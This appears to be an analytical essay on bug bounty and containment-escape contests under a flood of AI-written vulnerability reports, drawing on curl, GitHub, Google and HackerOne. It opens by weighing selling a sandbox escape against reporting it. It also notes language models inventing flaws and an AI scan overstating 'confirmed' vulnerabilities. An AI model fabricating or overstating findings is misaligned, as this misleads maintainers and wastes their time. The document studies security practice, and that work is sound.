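An entrant who has already built an escape has spent the hours and only has to choose between reporting it and selling it. With five entrants in the contest, reporting it is worth 67% of $50,000, or about $33,600. A private buyer might offer $100,000 in four quarterly payments that stop if the maker repairs the flaw. If the flaw has an 80% chance of surviving each quarter, that offer is worth about $73,800, far more than the contest. If the chance is only 20%, the offer is worth $31,200, slightly less than the contest. Frequent rediscovery by AI should therefore make private sales less attractive, although a buyer who pays everything at once can still beat the contest's offer. This comparison doesn't apply to people who would refuse to sell an attack at any price.

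### The flood of reports

The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data, has published an unusually full account of its bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes how the reports changed within a few months. From 2019, the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to be correct, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in flaws that language models had made up. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

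Checking the reports had become more expensive than the rewards. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for at least half an hour and sometimes for three hours. At a 5% success rate, that is 30 to 240 person-hours for every real flaw. Even 30 hours would cost $3,000 at $100 an hour, while the average reward was about $1,150. A host that budgets only for prizes could easily overlook the larger expense of checking reports.

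When curl returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards, the false reports had almost disappeared. Reports arrived at about twice the rate of 2025, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Asked what had caused the improvement, Stenberg, posting as bagder, credited the tools rather than the end of the bounty: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no similar surge in 2025, so the bounty alone doesn't explain curl's.

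The better reports brought a different problem, a heavy workload. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. The team refused vulnerability reports for all of July so that its members could rest. In October, Stenberg announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, including one rated high, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021.

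Other programmes cut back too. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in the spring. GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty programme in two on 27 July. Anyone can still enter the public part, but the better rewards are now for invited researchers.

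| Severity of the flaw | Public programme | Invited programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub previously paid anyone $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News. To qualify for an invitation, a researcher now needs one critical finding, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. A researcher whose first finding is critical therefore gets a third of the invited rate for it. If Wang and colleagues are right that high rewards attract skilled newcomers, GitHub may now attract fewer of them.

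On 1 October, Google's bounty programme for its own open-source software, which includes the programming language Go, stopped accepting reports of product flaws. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems through which the software is built and distributed (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had paid between $100 and $31,337 per product flaw. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

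On HackerOne, however, the proportion of valid submissions stayed fairly steady while the total grew by about 76% in the year to March 2026, according to company records reported in Aggarwal and Singh's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*. Aggarwal and Singh are both HackerOne executives, and the company sells services for handling the surge. Google gave no figures, so its complaint is hard to compare with HackerOne's data. One possible explanation for the difference is that anyone can feed Google's public code to a model and submit the output, whereas many companies on HackerOne offer live services that an entrant has to attack.

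HackerOne's data on repairs is more worrying. Companies fixed about 46% fewer flaws each month, and the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew more than twentyfold. Companies resolved fewer than 40% of critical flaws, down from over 83%. The average repair time fell by about 80%, but that average presumably covers only repaired flaws, so it could improve while difficult flaws remained unfixed.

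AI-assisted searching finds real flaws. According to Stenberg, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over about ten months before May 2026, and perhaps a dozen or more of the flaws were vulnerabilities. PwnEscape and several of the winning attacks at Pwn2Own Berlin also involved AI models. The tools are less reliable at judging what they have found. A scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team accepted only one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes another scan that produced 45 findings. Five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing but would not win a security prize.

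### Ways to reduce the burden

Many programmes now ask for a working demonstration. GitHub began to insist on one in May, and says it welcomes AI-assisted reports if the researcher has checked them. Google demanded stronger evidence for some open-source reports in March. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks for "higher-quality proof". Both companies cut back further within months, so the requirement did not solve their problem.

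Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, argues that proof removes false reports but doesn't help when real ones arrive faster than anyone can fix the bugs. This fits curl's experience better than Google's, since Google was still complaining of invalid reports in October. Proof is also easier to produce than it was. Stenberg finds that models now often write good demonstrations, which used to be difficult. A demonstration helps most if it has to succeed against the host's own target, because if a program crashes something on the entrant's computer, staff must still decide whether the crash matters.

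Requiring a deposit with each report would discourage people who send them in bulk. Suppose a report costs nothing to write and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $10,000. Sending it is worth $10 on average, so the sender would expect to lose money if the host charged a $50 deposit and kept it when the report was invalid. For someone with an even chance of winning, the deposit would be small compared with the expected $5,000. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because handling international payments and refunds takes work and a charge would put off some people with real findings, but he has not ruled it out. There is little evidence on whether deposits work, since none of the programmes described here has adopted one.

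Limits based on reputation are more common. GitHub lets people without a sufficient record on HackerOne submit up to four initial reports, which is enough for a newcomer with one good discovery. Pwn2Own's minimum-earnings rule in Ireland was stricter. Curl had found that HackerOne's reputation system and other settings did not keep out enough bad reports.

Strict limits also shut out newcomers, and new discoveries depend on newcomers, according to Maillart and colleagues. Trail of Bits pointed out in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) that newcomers cannot earn an invitation if they never get the chance to build a reputation. A small allowance like GitHub's seems a better compromise than a minimum for past earnings, though someone can get around the allowance by opening several accounts.

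Companies can also use AI to sort the reports. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* puts the time to check a report at five minutes, down from 20. Anthropic and HackerOne both profit from that claim. The page doesn't show how often the system rejects a real flaw, and in a containment contest one such mistake could matter more than all the time saved.

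Planting flags, secrets that entrants must retrieve to prove a break, is the most promising way for a sandbox contest to handle AI-written reports. Flags have let Google's kernel programme keep paying for AI-assisted finds, although that programme and Google's open-source bounty have different targets, which limits the comparison. A flag would still miss a partial leak that doesn't expose the secret, so a contest with lower prize tiers needs either several flags or people to judge what the flag misses.

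Entry rules don't help with repairs. During the pause, Google kept open its Patch Rewards Program, which pays people who improve the security of its open-source projects. A contest host could similarly offer a bonus for a tested fix, which would be especially useful for flaws in software that volunteers maintain. It could also reserve engineers for the weeks after the contest closes, when a team that has just paid for twenty escapes will most need help fixing them.
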